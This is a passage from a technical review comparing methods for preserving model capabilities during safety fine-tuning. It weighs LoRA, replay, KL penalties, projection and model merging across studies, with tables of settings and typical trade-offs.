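LoRA preserved ability well in two other studies of safety training. Their settings differed from those of Sun and colleagues in almost every respect.

| | Sun and colleagues | *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Xue and Mirzasoleiman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | The same two, plus Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek reasoning models (7B, 8B, 14B) |
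| Safety data | 10,000 harmful requests | About 4,000 jailbreak prompts | Short refusals from DirectRefusal |
| LoRA rank | Not stated | 8 (16 for the 14B model) | 1 in the main tests |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Full learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Passes with LoRA | 3 of SFT, then 1 of DPO | 3 of SFT or 1 of DPO | Up to 10 of SFT |

Differences in starting model can't explain the whole conflict, because two of the studies used the same Llama and Qwen models. Their results nearly agree where they overlap. After SFT with LoRA, both models lost two points on MMLU in one study and one point in the other. The collapse appeared on IFEval and after SFT followed by DPO, neither of which *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tested.

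Sun and colleagues also found that LoRA wasn't always worse than full fine-tuning. When they trained Llama with DPO alone, LoRA left its IFEval score at 59.0%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 41.2%. With SFT alone, LoRA did worse, at 51.2% against 57.1%. The score fell to 16.8% only when they combined the two stages.

The learning rate is the most likely cause of the collapse. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA at ten times the learning rate used in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, and their SFT stage processed about two and a half times as many examples. The resulting Llama model refused 80.8% of toxic WildChat requests, compared with 59.4% after full fine-tuning, so it had learned enough about refusing. It also scored 10.3% on GPQA, far below random guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Refusals or badly formatted replies could account for part of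 the collapse.

A high learning rate may have biased the third study in the opposite direction, toward LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both methods, so their rate for full fine-tuning was 50 times that of the other two studies. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that too high a rate tends to cause catastrophic forgetting in full fine-tuning, while too low a rate makes LoRA learn slowly. LoRA's advantage on the reasoning models may partly exist because full fine-tuning did more damage than necessary.

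Even the listed LoRA learning rates aren't strictly comparable. Both favorable studies set α to 16, so the scaling factor α/r is 16 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 8. The same learning rate can therefore change the weights by different amounts.

The effect of rank is unclear too. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that forgetting rose steadily with LoRA's rank when Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on mathematics at a fixed learning rate. In the safety experiments of *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, rank made only a slight difference, with more ability lost at very low ranks. Nobody can say whether rank contributed to the collapse without knowing which rank Sun and colleagues used.

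The published results don't show whether the collapse comes from LoRA itself or from its settings. Researchers could test this by repeating the two-stage training with LoRA at several ranks and learning rates, then comparing IFEval scores at equal safety.

### LoRA outside safety training

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning also disagree about LoRA, and the learning rate again explains some of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) re-tests an influential 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. The researchers reproduced this pattern when they used only the learning rate that was best for learning, but when they varied the rate, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

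*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning and LoRA when the model has learned equally well with both. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer 168 new MMLU questions with each method, but forgot how to answer 188 others with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On a medical test, it forgot slightly more with LoRA.

LoRA looks better against other methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six of them, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings. In one of the other three, the selected learning rate was unusually high and LoRA caused the most forgetting.

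The result most like the collapse comes from medical training. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA lowered a Qwen2.5 model's average on five unrelated tests by 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning, and taught the model less about the medical guidelines. The largest gap was on IFEval, where LoRA lowered the score by 11.1 points. Instruction-following may be especially vulnerable to LoRA. If so, studies that leave out IFEval will make LoRA look safer than it is.

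The paper's suggested explanation is hard to reconcile with the optimistic account of LoRA. It cites evidence that LoRA can add strong new directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the original weights, and that these directions harm performance on unrelated tasks. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* uses almost the same geometry to explain why LoRA does so little harm. Being perpendicular to the original model's main directions apparently isn't enough to predict whether an update will be harmless.

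### Who runs the comparisons?

When researchers compare mitigations for safety training, the method that performs best has often been the one they set out to promote. Lin and colleagues favored model averaging, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* recommends LoRA, and Sun and colleagues found that projection did best. This can happen without bad faith, since researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than the alternatives.

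Niu and colleagues also compared their projection method, NSPO, with several other methods and, unusually for this field, reported the variation across three runs. BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, came closest to NSPO. With Llama 3 8B, BFPO scored higher on school mathematics (78.3% against 76.4%), but 29.7% of SORRY-Bench attacks succeeded, compared with 16.8% for NSPO. A third method, W-DOOR, made Qwen2.5-7B slightly safer on SORRY-Bench than NSPO did, but cut its school mathematics score from 81.7% to 57.9%. NSPO offered the best balance of safety and ability among the three, though this comparison also lacks a test of over-refusal.

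*CapTrack* (2026) compares merging and LoRA more neutrally, but for training on legal text. Both methods reduced forgetting only by reducing how much legal skill the model gained. *CapTrack* concludes that restraining the whole update can't reduce forgetting without also reducing learning, and that protecting particular abilities probably requires methods aimed at them. In principle, that favors projection or well-chosen replay, but *CapTrack* didn't test either on refusals.

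Replay has mixed results outside safety too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls it the most effective remedy in its review of earlier work. In the Brazilian medical study, mixing in an equal amount of general web text reduced the average loss from 1.9 to 1.4 points in a smaller training run but made almost no difference in a larger one.

### Combining remedies

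The remedies work in different ways, so a developer can use several at once. The strongest evidence for combining them comes from *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tests replay and a KL penalty on top of LoRA in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each reduced forgetting, and the two together worked best. With a weak penalty, the models learned the new task as well as they did with ordinary LoRA and forgot less than a seventh as much.

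*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a different penalty to LoRA, based on examples of the old skills. The penalty improved the balance between learning and forgetting when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics, and it protected the old skills better when the examples came from more datasets. Neither study trained models to refuse. These additions could be harder to combine with safety training, because general examples and badly placed KL penalties can both push a model back towards compliance.

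Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested a combination for refusal training. They took a finished LoRA update for the 14-billion-weight reasoning model and removed the parts that overlapped with the strongest directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe, so they enlarged the rest of the update by up to a quarter. The best version beat ordinary LoRA on both safety and reasoning when they measured reasoning with AIME or GPQA. It did slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on another. Adding a penalty for overlap during training made no significant difference.

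The main safety comparisons leave some obvious combinations untested. Sun et al. and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* both tested LoRA and general data separately, but not together. Adding a small set of the model's own answers to ordinary questions to LoRA training might prevent the IFEval collapse, and testing this would take little compute.

### The four families side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier results for each remedy. Its entries describe typical outcomes, and changing the settings can reverse any of them.

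| Family | Data needed | Compute | Usual effect on safety | Usual effect on ability | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Examples of every skill to keep, preferably answered by the model itself | Up to about twice the training time or more | Smaller safety gain | Partial recovery, best for skills in the mix | General examples teach compliance or an unfamiliar style |
| Penalties on change | None for a plain weight penalty; ordinary prompts or examples for targeted ones | A KL penalty added 34% to 37% to each reinforcement-learning step for Niu and colleagues | Smaller gain if the penalty covers harmful prompts; little loss if it covers only harmless ones | Partial protection | A strong penalty keeps the model from learning to refuse |
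| Confining the update | None for LoRA; 50 to 2,000 examples for projection | LoRA needs less memory; projection added 5% to 8% per step in reinforcement learning and 61% in SFT | Often close to plain training, sometimes weaker | Close to the original in the best runs | LoRA can ruin instruction-following; projection leaves skills outside its examples exposed |
| Merging | None for the merge; test data to choose the ratio | Almost none, plus a round of tests for each ratio | Smaller gain, sometimes much smaller | Recovers much of the loss | Safety can collapse while the merged model is still close to the safety-trained one |
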